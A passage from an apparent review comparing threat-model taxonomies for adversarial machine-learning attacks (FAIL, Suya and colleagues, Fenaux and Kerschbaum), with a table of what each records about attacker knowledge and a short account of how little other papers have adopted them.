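FRAME also shows how the old labels can affect a company's decisions. It estimates an attack's chance of success from published results. A language model extracted these results from papers, along with details such as whether the attack was white-box or black-box. When the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. Even a perfect extraction would copy each paper's own use of "black-box", so results that depended on the target's training data could raise the estimated risk from attackers who don't have that data.

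### Precision against ease of use

The three research schemes have different gaps:

| Item | FAIL | Suya and colleagues | Fenaux and Kerschbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | Yes | No | No |
| Exact architecture | Yes | No | Yes |
| Target's own data or similar data | Yes | Treated as the same | Yes |
| Form of the answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of queries | Separate budget | Only whether there are any | Yes |
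| Knowledge of the defence | No | No | Yes |
| What the attacker can change | Yes | No | In the rules of the game |

For a single paper on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum's four categories seem the best choice. An author can fill them in without the symbols or the proofs, and only needs to add the query limit. A paper on malware also needs FAIL's entries for features and leverage. Suya and colleagues' table is too coarse to describe one attack, but it is good for finding gaps in a large literature, because with finer entries nearly every attack would have its own cell.

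Evidence of adoption is limited to individual papers. Shapira and colleagues cite the FAIL paper as an example of targeted poisoning but sort attackers into white-box, black-box and grey-box. Serrano and colleagues adopted the DUMB cases, which are simpler than any of the three schemes, but changed the meaning of "different dataset". Fenaux and Kerschbaum report that only two of the papers they compared used an existing evaluation framework, RobustBench, which suggests that researchers are slow to adopt shared tools in general.
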